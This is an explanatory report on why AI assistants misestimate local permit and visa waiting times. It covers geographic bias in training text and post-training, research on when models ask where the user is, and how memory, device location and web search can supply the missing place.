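An assistant can give a wrong duration because it assumes the wrong place (*wrong-place error*). Even when it has the right place, its estimate can be too close to the duration in a better-documented one (*pull*). Naming the city should correct a wrong-place error, but it doesn't remove pull.

Researchers have measured wrong-place errors for laws and other facts. The evidence for pull is thinner and mostly indirect.

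### A wrong-place error as a weighted sum

When the user names no place, the chance of getting a particular duration depends on how likely the assistant is to assume each place and how likely it is to give that duration for it:

P(t) = Σ P(place) × P(t | place)

P(t) is the chance that the answer is t weeks, P(t | place) is the chance of that answer if the assistant assumes a given place, and Σ means adding the products for all places. The formula describes how answers would be distributed if many people asked the same question, not what happens inside the model.

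Suppose there are only three places, each with a single duration. All the numbers are invented.

| Place | Chance that the assistant assumes it | Time there | Chance × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 6 weeks | 4.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 12 weeks | 2.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 40 weeks | 4.0 |

The most likely answer is 6 weeks, and the average answer is 4.2 + 2.4 + 4.0 = 10.6 weeks. With either answer, a user in place C would expect a permit more than half a year too early. The average is close to right for place B, but only by coincidence.

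Place A can dominate the answers even if the assistant is unbiased, because 70% of the people who ask may live there. If the assistant gives place A more weight than its share of users, that bias makes the problem worse.

An assistant that assumes the United States must also pick a city or use a national average, and this second guess may not be visible in its answer.

### Pull as a blend

Pull can be written as a blend of two durations:

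estimate = (1 − w) × time in the user's place + w × time in the documented place

The weight w runs from 0 (the estimate depends only on the user's place) to 1 (the user's place has no influence). If the user names place C and half the weight is on place A, the estimate is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 6 = 23 weeks, which is better than 6 but still 17 weeks too short. With w = 0.1, the estimate would be 36.6 weeks, which is accurate enough for most plans.

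Someone who has only a vague figure for one town can sensibly adjust it a little toward the figures from places with similar rules and queues. These aren't necessarily the places with the most web pages.

### What the training text contains

*Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) tested which countries ten language models assume by calculating how likely each model was to continue 955 variants of the phrase "I live in" with each of 127 countries. GPT-2, released in 2019, was nine times as likely to continue with Canada as with Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

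Schwöbel and colleagues call a country *erased* if its share of the world's English speakers is more than three times the probability a model gives it. Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini were erased in all ten models. The researchers measured the extent of erasure by summing share × log(share ÷ probability) over the erased countries, so a score of 0 means no country was erased.

GPT-NeoX, one of the larger models, scored 0.46 when the researchers compared its probabilities with each country's share of English speakers. The score fell to 0.08 when they used each country's share of mentions in the model's training text instead, so the probabilities matched the text much more closely than the population. This fits the idea that frequent mentions raise the probability a model gives a country, but Schwöbel and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and did not establish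 the cause. The models are also old, and they were completing a sentence about where someone lives, not answering a question about permits.

Several studies have tried to measure how much English web text comes from the United States. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) located the servers of 175,000 pages from C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, and found that 51.3% of the pages were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages, there were about 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, 6 from Pakistan and 3 from Nigeria. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) applied a similar method to five collections and found that most pages came from American servers and most of the rest from other English-speaking countries.

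Sorting web pages by server location can overcount the United States, since a business in Lagos may rent space in an American data centre. Sorting them by endings such as .ca or .ng undercounts it, because few American sites use .us, as *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) points out.

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) avoids both problems by counting the countries that image captions refer to. The United States came first in four collections, with 14% to 21% of the captions that could be matched to a country. In a fifth collection, Iceland came first, possibly because of repeated content. Captions differ from the text that chat models mainly learn from, but these shares suggest that the 51.3% for servers overstates how much of the content is about the United States.

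None of these counts shows how many pages state a permit time. New Zealand is small, but its building ministry publishes detailed figures on how long councils take to process permits, so these times may be better documented there than in much larger countries.

### Facts that appear rarely

Once the user has named a place, the model needs to have learned how long a permit or visa takes there. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested how much a model's accuracy on trivia questions depends on the number of relevant documents in its training text. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

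The researchers tested in two ways whether questions with few relevant documents are simply harder. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had previously had many documents.

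The retraining is the best causal evidence for any of the proposed explanations, but it has limits. The document counts are rough, because only a third of the documents in a manual check contained enough information to answer the question. The models are several generations old. Kandpal and colleagues show that models get rare facts wrong, but they don't show that the wrong answers resemble those for a well-documented place. A model that never learned the permit time in Suva, the capital of Fiji, could overestimate or underestimate it.

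Mor-Lan and colleagues found evidence that models' errors lean towards the United States. When their questions named no place, models defaulted to American answers. They also repeated the questions with the place stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", and calculated what share of each model's errors were the American answer. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their errors (a correlation of 0.64).

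American answers can make up a larger share of a model's errors even when there are fewer of them. One model might give 6 American answers among 30 errors, or 20%, while a better model gives 4 among 10, or 40%. Still, the errors that remain in strong models don't seem to be random.

These errors were also replacements rather than blends, because there is no sensible compromise between the peso and the dollar. When the answer is a number of weeks, a model could blend two figures and answer 23 every time, or it could answer 40 half the time and 6 the other half. The average is the same, but a user who asks twice may notice that something is wrong if the answers alternate between 40 and 6.

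### Training after the web text

After a chat model learns from web text, its developer uses example answers and ratings to make it more helpful, a stage called *post-training*. If most of the raters were American, they might reward answers that suit Americans. Wang and Suresh list this as a possible cause of the defaults they found, citing *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024).

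That study found a shift towards American opinions, but it didn't test the effect of American raters. Of the four chat models it examined, only Llama 2 Chat learned from human ratings, while the other three learned from GPT-4's ratings.

Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with answers from people in seven countries. Before post-training, Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion. Afterwards, it was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The model also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not significantly relative to opinion in Germany or Australia.

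One of their results is evidence against a simple explanation based on ratings. The scoring model used to train a chat model called Starling rated the United States above 99.4% of other countries, but Starling's own views of countries showed little trace of that ranking and stayed close to those of the model it was built on. Similar opinions can also be a coincidence. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models agreed closely with people in the United States, but also in Chile, Thailand and Mongolia, and Mongolian raters are an unlikely explanation for the agreement with Mongolia.

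In newer work on other tasks, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. In every model family, American answers to non-English questions became more common after post-training. The post-trained models also gave answers from more countries per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (0.95). Much of the effect may therefore come from models adding an American example to a list. The effect on waiting times could be smaller when a user asks for one number, since the model would not be giving a list.

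In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven pairs of models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented conflicts. Before post-training, the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral towards China. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven pairs shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home region.

Six out of seven could be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. The Western models shifted away from China, which isn't the same as shifting towards the United States. The title is also stronger than the experiment can support, because Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training, which uses data as well as human judgement.

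The data used in post-training lean the same way as the web text. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examined words that differ between American and British English, and found that 76% of those in 21 public post-training datasets were American. By a broader measure that includes grammar and phrasing, 72% to 80% of the text in six web and book collections leaned American. Spelling is only a rough sign of place, since a Filipino may also write "color". But if both stages favour the United States, we can't tell from a finished model which of them caused its default.

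### The language of the question

The language of the question has the best-documented effect on which place a model assumes. Wang and Suresh found a difference between English and Chinese prompts that remained when they left out any one model or subject area, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual prompts.

One plausible reason is that English terms such as "income tax" often appear near the names of American agencies, and their Chinese equivalents near Chinese ones. Wang and Suresh say their audit can't confirm this. Ratings, small differences in translation or hidden location settings added by the companies could also contribute to the pattern.

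Language changes P(place) in the weighted sum, but it may not change the model's information about a place if Alrajeh's results for Saudi law apply more widely.

### Too long or too short

Neither error always makes the estimate too short. For pull, the error is

w × (time in the documented place − time in the user's place)

so it is positive whenever the documented place is slower. If the documented place takes 40 weeks and the user's place 6, half the weight again gives 23 weeks, which is now 17 too many.

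An American default can also produce an estimate that is far too long. San Francisco's median of 280 days for housing permits would mislead a developer in Austin, where the median is 91. Someone in Sydney who wants a visa for France might hear about the 21-month wait for a US visa interview and give up on the trip. If the assistant instead uses San Antonio's average of 2.3 days, almost anyone building a house will get an estimate that is too short.

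If assistants turn out to consistently underestimate waiting times, an American default can't be the only cause. A more likely cause would be that they repeat the legal limits, service targets and outdated figures that offices publish, which would tend to be too short in any country where queues are growing.

### A test that would separate the errors

None of the studies discussed so far checks the permit or visa times an assistant gives for different places against official figures. Daitx and Amar came closest with their student questions.

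A direct test would ask an assistant the same question without naming a place, with an American city and with several other places, for example "How many weeks does a permit for a new house take in Seattle?" The researchers would repeat each version perhaps 30 times in new conversations, with memory, device location and web search switched off. They should include places with fast and slow permits, both inside and outside the United States. Otherwise they could not tell a bias towards American times from a general tendency to give estimates that are too short or too long.

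For visas, the question could be "How long is the wait for a US visitor visa interview?" This specifies the destination and leaves only the applicant's city open, and the State Department's uniform measure makes the answers easier to score. The version that names an American city would have to be omitted, so the question could test whether answers favor well-documented consulates, but not whether they favor American cities.

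Some answers will contain no number. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with and without a stated country. Without one, GPT-4o failed to answer 64% of the questions in a group about cities. Refusals, clarifying questions and lists of several countries need their own categories, because leaving them out would make the assistant look more willing to guess than it is.

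To measure wrong-place errors, the researchers should compare a model's answers to questions that name no place with its answers for named places, not with the official times, because a model might answer for Seattle and also get Seattle's time wrong. If 7 in 10 answers to questions that name no place match the model's usual answer for Seattle and no other city, the weight on Seattle is about 0.7. This only works if the model gives clearly different times for the cities in the test.

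Pull shows up in the answers for named places, which the researchers would compare with official times from a single date. The three invented places would give these results if half the weight, or half the answers, came from place A:

| Place named | Official time | Answers if the model blends | Answers if it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 weeks | 6 | 6 |
| B | 12 weeks | 9 | Half 12, half 6 |
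| C | 40 weeks | 23 | Half 40, half 6 |

In both cases the average answer lies on the line 3 + 0.5 × official time, where the slope of 0.5 equals 1 − w. The average answer equals the official time at 6 weeks, which identifies place A as the source of the pull. If the two were equal at about 19 weeks, the average of the three places, the model would probably be hedging towards a typical duration instead.

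Errors from outdated data could be mistaken for the influence of heavily documented places. Visa waits such as Chennai's can change greatly within a year, and a model without web search has no data on changes after its training. The researchers should also score the answers against official figures from the training period, or choose places whose waits have been stable. The question and the official figure must use the same measure, such as the legal limit or the actual wait.

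The same test could help identify causes if the researchers ran it on models with published training text. They could count the documents that mention both a city and its permit times, much as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia, and check whether w is smaller for cities with more documents. Running the test before and after post-training would show which stage adds the pull.

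## Do assistants ask where the user is, and when should they?

Chat assistants usually answer a vague question instead of asking for the missing fact. In recent tests with factual and research questions, they asked in 0% to about 34% of cases. None of these tests used questions about permits or visas, so it is unknown how often assistants respond to "How long will my permit take?" by asking where the user is.

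### Questions with the place removed

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, took factual questions that named a place, removed the place and collected the correct answers for several places. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1996 for Nigeria. They had to make such questions because the people who compiled earlier test sets had often rejected them as ambiguous, so those test sets revealed little about which place a system assumes.

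When questions didn't name a place, a system that searched Wikipedia gave the right answer for the United States in 23.8% of cases, for India in 10.0% and for rarely mentioned places in 2.9%. The first two figures are based on only 42 and 20 questions. Adding the place to the question, as in "in Tokyo", raised overall accuracy about fourfold, from 6.1% to 25.0%.

In 2021, a small model trained to recognise place-dependent questions was right in 81% of cases, compared with 84% for people. But the systems that answered the questions could not ask where the user was, because the test scored only answers.

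### How often newer models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because they didn't specify a region, such as a question about when a television series starts, which differs between the United States and Britain. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most 5% of the ambiguous questions.

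When Su and Cardie asked models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised most of the ambiguous ones. The researchers conclude that models detect ambiguity without showing it. But many models also called clear questions ambiguous, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion. A model that labels most questions ambiguous can't use that label to decide when to ask.

Asking was more common in *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), which removed the main person or thing from 142 factual questions. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers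 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information.

The rate for permit questions is probably lower than 33.7%, because "How long does a building permit take?" reads like a complete question, while "this chief" clearly refers to someone the user hasn't named.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing what agents do when the place is missing. They studied deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report. They removed limits such as place, period or population from each question. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 1.7% of cases on one set of questions and never on the other two. Two smaller agents never asked, although one of them doesn't support follow-up messages.

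GPT-5.4 stated an assumption in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the set, and otherwise gave no indication that the scope was missing. Removing the scope generally made the reports less useful but didn't significantly change the accuracy of their citations. A user could therefore receive a carefully sourced report on permits in the wrong country.

Agents that carry out tasks sometimes ask more. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions with simulated office tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23%. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of the sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude. Frequent questions don't guarantee success, but this doesn't show that asking did harm, because the models differ in other ways too.

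| Test | Models | What was missing | Share of cases with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Cardie | Ten models, mostly from 2023 to 2025 | Various details | Up to about 5% |
| Sadi and colleagues | Five open-weight models | Main person or thing | 33.7%, including refusals |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with search tools | Scope, such as place or period | 0% to 1.7% |
| Wen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with search tools | Scope, technical terms and preferences | 13% to 18% |
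| *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* | GPT-5.2 | Details of office tasks | 52% |
| *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Details of office tasks | 23% |

Wang and Suresh's audit of assumed countries can't add a rate to this table because it had no separate category for replies that only asked "Which country do you mean?" Its five answer categories add up to about 100% in every condition, so the coders must have counted any such replies as answers, most likely generic ones.

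### Why models answer at once

One possible reason is how developers collect ratings for training. Raters usually see a conversation and choose the better of two next replies. A complete answer then looks more helpful than a question, even if it assumes the wrong place. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages models from asking.

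They tested a remedy that continues the conversation for another turn before raters choose between replies. Suppose one rater has a house in Leeds and another in Austin. Both see a direct answer that suits Austin and a reply that asks where the house is. Each rater answers the question, reads the resulting estimate and then chooses. The question is preferred if it leads to a correct estimate for both raters, since the direct answer was right for only one. If the two replies do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, so the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

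Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on these two-turn ratings and compared them with models trained on ordinary ratings. The experiment used factual questions, with simulated users instead of human raters. The two-turn ratings improved F1, which combines the share of expected answers a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, by 4 to 5 points. They also made the models about 3% more accurate at judging whether to ask. Changing the ratings can therefore help, but the experiment doesn't establish that ordinary ratings caused the behaviour of ChatGPT or Claude.

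Work by Malaviya and colleagues indirectly supports the explanation. When raters knew more about the user's situation, they agreed with one another more often and based fewer judgements on surface features such as style. A rater who doesn't know where the user lives can't mark down a fluent answer for covering the wrong country.

Benchmarks may have a similar effect. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) estimates that 16% to over 50% of the questions in several widely used benchmarks are underspecified. If a benchmark accepts only one answer, a model can earn a point by guessing but not by asking a clarifying question.

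Even in Sadi and colleagues' study of clarification, raters at first labelled most replies that only asked for the missing information as wrong answers. The researchers corrected this in a later review, reclassifying 238 replies to the incomplete questions. The final clarification rate of 33.7% corresponds to 239 replies, so without the review it would have been almost zero.

Instructions to be direct may also stop assistants from asking where the user is. In Wang and Suresh's audit, asking for a direct and concise answer did little to make models choose one country, unlike the one-answer instruction. But the audit didn't measure whether either instruction stopped models from asking. Sadi and colleagues told all their models to answer "accurately and concisely", and about a third of the replies still asked or declined to answer.

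More reasoning doesn't seem to make models ask enough clarifying questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test with ambiguous programming tasks, nearly all models asked fewer questions than the tasks required. Letting a model think before it replied improved the code but didn't lead to more questions.

### Teaching models when to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that telling a model to ask is not enough, because the models tested either asked every time or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing fact. The researchers therefore trained a model with two rewards. The first depends on whether the user's question was ambiguous and teaches the model when to ask. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, so "Which city is the house in?" should earn more than "Could you tell me more?"

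The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), also trained to clarify, asked about 85.6% of vague instructions. Its decisions about whether to ask were correct in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. If both figures come from the same test cases, it must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the clear instructions. Training an agent to ask more can therefore also lead it to ask unnecessary questions.

*LHAW* (2026) found that models can ask too many or too few questions during long tasks. GPT-5.2 asked more than necessary in 38% of the trials in which it asked any questions, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. Another language model made these judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

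Medicine already has a benchmark that rewards models for asking questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores health conversations against 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *Medmarks* (2026). One of its seven themes, context-seeking, tests whether a model asks for important clinical details that are missing, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). Another theme tests whether advice suits the health care available in different parts of the world.

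A similar test for permits could give credit for asking about the city and the type of work, and deduct points for an estimate that assumes both without saying so. It would also need some questions that already state both, so that a model couldn't score well by always asking.

### When a question is worth another turn

An assistant should ask when the expected error that the question removes is greater than the cost of another turn:

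expected error without asking − expected error after asking > cost of a turn

The three invented places from the previous section show how this works. Suppose the chance that the user lives there is 0.7 for A (6 weeks), 0.2 for B (12 weeks) and 0.1 for C (40 weeks). If the assistant answers "6 weeks", it is right for A, 6 weeks out for B and 34 weeks out for C:

0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 34 = 4.6 weeks

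No other single answer has a smaller expected error. Answering with the average of 10.6 weeks would raise the expected error to about 6.4 weeks, because most users live in A.

If the assistant knows the correct time for each place, asking where the user is removes the whole 4.6 weeks. Typing a city's name takes a few seconds, so the question is clearly worthwhile for someone about to book a builder.

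Asking helps less if the assistant's figures are poor. Suppose its estimates for B and C fall halfway between the true values and A's 6 weeks, at 9 and 23 weeks. The expected error after asking is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 17 = 2.3 weeks, so asking removes only half of the original error.

#### When lateness costs more

A permit that arrives later than expected can mean paying a builder to wait or missing the dry season, while an early one is usually a minor inconvenience. The next table shows the expected loss from each answer if being a week late is as bad as being a week early, five times as bad or ten times as bad. One unit is the loss from a permit arriving one week early.

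| Answer | Equal cost | Lateness costs 5 times as much | Lateness costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4.6 | 23.0 | 46.0 |
| 12 weeks | 7.0 | 18.2 | 32.2 |
| 40 weeks | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 |

If being late is more than about 2.3 times as bad as being early, "12 weeks" is a better answer than "6 weeks". If it is ten times as bad, the best answer is "40 weeks". An assistant that doesn't know where the user is can protect the few users in C only by giving the other nine in ten an estimate that is far too long.

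Asking therefore helps more as the penalty for lateness grows. Even compared with the best single answer, it saves 4.6 units when the penalties are equal, 18.2 when the penalty for lateness is five times as large, and 29.4 when it is ten times as large, again assuming that the assistant knows the correct times.

#### When the place is almost certain

If the user has already mentioned a street in place A, the chances might be 0.98 for A, 0.015 for B and 0.005 for C. The expected error of answering "6 weeks" is then 0.015 × 6 + 0.005 × 34 = 0.26 weeks, or about two days. Asking where the user is would add little, and stating the scope, as in "In A, this takes about 6 weeks", would let the occasional user who is not in A correct the assistant.

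An assistant also doesn't need to ask where the user is when the answer is the same everywhere. The UK's three-week target for visitor visas applies worldwide, so an assistant can give that target without knowing the user's city, though it might need the city to estimate the actual wait.

The same calculation helps to choose what to ask. If the assistant knows the user is in San Francisco, where the wait ranges from a day to many months, asking about the type of work is more useful. If it knows neither the location nor the type of work, it can ask for both in one message.

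### Reasons not to ask

Frequent questions make an assistant tedious to use. Wang and Suresh point out that questions can especially burden newcomers and international students, who may not know the local terms. An assistant should therefore ask for something the user is likely to know, such as their city, instead of which authority has jurisdiction.

An assistant could also ask too many questions at once. Malaviya and colleagues had models list the missing facts for vague queries, which produced an average of more than nine follow-up questions per query. People considered about 76% of a sample of these questions important, but few users would answer nine questions to learn how long a permit takes.

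Asking for the location every time would waste many turns. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Clarify-Then-Search* with 518 queries based on searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. They removed details from each query and had a model ask one question about what was missing. A simulated user answered from the full query, or said "unknown" if it didn't contain the answer.

Depending on the model, 14% to 50% of the questions asked about the region. When a question asked only about the region, the simulated user answered "unknown" 75% to 87% of the time. That probably overstates how often such questions are wasted, because real people usually know where they live. Still, if the full query named no region, the region may often not have mattered.

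Even so, asking one question improved the search results on average for every model, raising the score for recovering the information in the reference answers from 19.4 out of 100 to between 22.5 and 26.5. For permits, assistants should ask about location because the answer depends on it, not because it is convenient to ask about.

Privacy is a more serious concern for visas than for permits. A city is enough for most permit questions. A visa estimate may require nationality, country of residence and sometimes country of birth, which someone with uncertain immigration status may not want to reveal. The assistant should explain why it needs these details and show where users who don't want to share them can look up the wait.

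Some users want only a rough estimate, for example to decide whether to build this year or next, and a reply that only asks where they are doesn't give them one. But timelines in the example's three places range from 6 to 40 weeks, so even a rough estimate can be wrong if the assistant doesn't know the location.

### A scoped answer

An assistant can give a useful answer and still ask where the user is. It can say that the time depends on the place, give figures for two or three named places, and end with the question. A user whose place is listed doesn't need to reply, and anyone else can see that none of the figures applies to them. Wang and Suresh similarly recommend that an assistant ask or briefly warn about scope, and that it start any answer for a single country by naming that country.

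In three of Wen and colleagues' four conditions, research agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that didn't notice the gap. This may not be evidence against stating assumptions, because the agents may have done so mainly when the question was especially vague, which would have made a good answer harder anyway. The score also measured only how well the report met the original need, not whether a scope statement helped a reader spot the mismatch.

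Suppose a user asks, "How long will my building permit take?" and gives no other details. An assistant that silently assumes a place might reply:

> A building permit usually takes four to eight weeks. Simple projects may be faster, and your local building department can give you an update once you've applied.

This reply is short and sounds helpful, but it doesn't say which place or kind of work the estimate covers. It could lead someone replacing windows in San Francisco to expect a month's wait for a permit that typically takes a day, and a developer of new housing there to expect a permit many months too early. Neither has any reason to doubt the estimate, so this is the worst of the three replies.

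An assistant could instead ask a bare question:

> Which city is the property in?

Asking only where the user is avoids a false estimate, and the question is easy to answer. However, it leaves out the type of work, so the assistant may need to ask again, and a user who wanted only a rough idea doesn't get one. It is still the best choice if the assistant has no reliable figures to offer.

A scoped answer could read:

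> It depends on the place and the type of work. In England, councils normally have 8 weeks to decide on planning permission for a home extension, and building regulations approval is separate. In New Zealand, councils have 20 working days to decide on a building consent, not counting time spent waiting for missing information. In San Francisco, small remodels typically get a permit in a day, but new housing takes months. Which city is your property in, and what type of permit do you need?

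This is the most useful reply for most people. The assistant shows how much the time varies, distinguishes legal limits from typical waits and asks for both missing facts. But the reply takes longer to read, and a user in Lagos learns only that the time varies. The assistant would also need to keep the list short and check that its figures are current, since an outdated figure is wrong even if its scope is clear.

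## Can memory, device location or web search supply the missing facts?

An assistant that already knew where the house is wouldn't have to ask. Earlier conversations and the device's location can suggest a place, but they rarely include the current wait time. A web search can find the wait time once the assistant knows the place.

### Clues in earlier conversations

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use facts that a person revealed only in passing. Each of its 1,936 questions depends on something about the user, such as country, age or religion, and comes with a history of earlier conversations. In one example, a fictional user asks which of "our banks" has the best interest rates. The only clue to the country is an old conversation in which the user rehearsed for a panel of community leaders from Bengaluru, so a good answer covers Indian banks.

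The published percentages correspond to 419 questions about location. Four models answered them under three conditions: with no information about the user, with the one relevant conversation, and with the country stated outright. The table gives the share of answers that fitted the user's country.

| Model | No information | Relevant conversation given | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.6% | 73.3% | 99.3% |
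| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 79.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.3% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 11.2% | 82.6% | 99.8% |
| Average | 9.8% | 82.6% | 99.7% |

Generic answers appear to have counted as misses in the 9.8% figure, along with answers for the wrong country. The paper doesn't state this, but Qwen3.5 27B, one of the four models in the table, judged which country each answer suited best and could also choose "all of the above" or "none of the above". A reply that only asked for the country would probably have counted as a miss too. Okite and colleagues do report that most answers without context assumed a Western setting.

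Even when given the relevant conversation, the models missed the user's country in about one case in six. For example, after a user had written about the Dictionary of Canadian Biography and volunteering "here", then asked for the best law school in the country, GPT-5.4-mini recommended Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

### Why retrieval misses the clue

Processing a long history with every message takes a lot of computation, so many systems retrieve only a few old conversations. They usually convert the question and each conversation into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when the texts have similar subjects, then retrieve the closest matches. A question about banks retrieves conversations about money, but not the one about the panel in Bengaluru.

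Okite and colleagues tested how often retrieval methods find the relevant conversation in a history of 200, using a hard subset of 895 questions about location, age and religion. Three standard methods placed it among the top five results in 0% to 0.7% of cases. The best system, which first summarises the history into notes, did so in 3.2%.

Picking five of the 200 conversations at random would have found the right one 2.5% of the time. The standard methods did worse than chance because the researchers deliberately chose a relevant conversation that was unlike the question and other conversations that resembled the question.

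The hard subset is therefore close to a worst case. Someone who has spent months planning an extension has probably discussed the house before, and a question about the permit should retrieve those conversations. The simplest method had the right conversation in its top five for 27% of all 1,936 questions.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often retrieval would lead to an answer for the right country. If retrieval finds the conversation with probability r, the share of fitting answers is about

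0.826 × r + 0.098 × (1 − r)

That gives 12% with r = 0.032, barely more than with no memory, and 46% with r = 0.5. Both estimates are probably too high, because the model also receives irrelevant conversations. Across all question types, Qwen's score fell from 74% with only the relevant material to 60% with a history of five conversations. With a history of 200, it scored 47.5%, almost the same as the 46.1% it scored with no history.

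A short saved note, such as "lives in Bengaluru", may work much better than a search through old conversations. If the assistant receives the note with every message, this resembles the last column of the table, where nearly all answers fitted. However, *LUCid* didn't test the saved notes of commercial assistants. The note may also be out of date or not apply to the house the user is asking about.

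### How assistants use the user's location

ChatGPT can use three kinds of location information when it searches the web, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. The first is an approximate location, such as a country, state or city, estimated from the user's IP address. The second is the device's location, which is shared only if the user turns on sharing. The third is any information in the user's saved memories about where they live.

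ChatGPT can add a user's estimated location to its search terms. If it estimates that a user is near San Francisco, a question about good restaurants nearby may become a search for top restaurants in San Francisco. OpenAI's examples are restaurants, local news and weather, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT would also add the location when a user asks about permit times.

Claude may also estimate a user's city or region from the IP address for features such as web search, and users can turn this off, according to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?*. *Does Claude use my team members' location?* describes the same practice for business customers and adds that Anthropic doesn't currently collect precise locations. Developers building their own assistants on Claude can pass a city, region, country and time zone to its search tool, as Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains. An app for builders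 in Auckland could therefore set the location once for all its users.

Some services share less. DuckDuckGo gives the models in Duck.ai, its chat service, the date, the user's time zone and the preferred units of measurement. Sharing the city is optional and off by default. A New Zealand time zone is almost enough to identify the country, but the Eastern time zone in the United States covers too many building departments to identify the relevant one.

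Ordinary search engines also use location. Google Search, for example, shows nearby results even for searches that don't mention a place. Google's Gemini assistant may work differently.

### When the device is in the wrong place

The user's location is what an assistant needs to suggest a restaurant, but it is only a hint about which office decides a permit or visa application.

| User | Location suggests | Where the application goes |
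|---|---|---|
| Lives in Berlin, renovating a house in Portugal | Berlin | The Portuguese municipality |
| Works in San Francisco, extending a house in Oakland | San Francisco | Oakland's building department |
| Indian citizen living in Toronto, needs a US visa, on holiday in Paris | Paris | A US post in Canada or India |
| Russian in Moscow, wants a US visitor visa | Moscow | The US post in Warsaw or Astana |
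| Lives in Leeds, uses a VPN with a server in New York | New York | Leeds City Council |

OpenAI warns that a VPN can distort the estimated location because it routes the connection through a server elsewhere. It advises people who get results for the wrong area to include their city, neighbourhood or postal code in the question. A question about the house in Portugal should include the address of the house.

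In the Moscow case, the location is correct and still points to the wrong office.

### Location that intrudes on the answer

Giving a model the user's location can also affect answers that have nothing to do with location. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) tested five models on 100 open-ended prompts that didn't depend on a place, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Col and Chan repeated each prompt for 193 countries and counted how often the answer mentioned the user's supposed location. When Qwen3-8B was told that the user was in Kiribati, it compared time to a tide in Kiribati.

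Without any location, the models mentioned the country in at most 0.04% of answers. With the country in the system prompt, the rates were much higher:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 3.8%
- Qwen3-8B: 6.7%
- GPT-5-nano: 12.2%
- Gemini 3 Flash: 12.5%
- Llama 3.1 8B: 21.6%

Llama's rate rose to 31.7% when the country appeared in both the system prompt and a user profile. The paper gives conflicting figures for Llama with the profile alone. It reports a rate of 22.3%, but also 1,714 mentions in 19,300 answers, which would be 8.9%.

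The system prompt may have caused part of the effect. Besides naming the country, it included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which a model can easily follow by adding a local reference. An assistant with a different system prompt might mention the location less often.

However, Col and Chan counted mainly exact place names, so they would have missed an answer that applied local customs or rules without naming the place. For permits, such an answer could do more harm than one that named the wrong city, because a homeowner would be less likely to notice the mistake.

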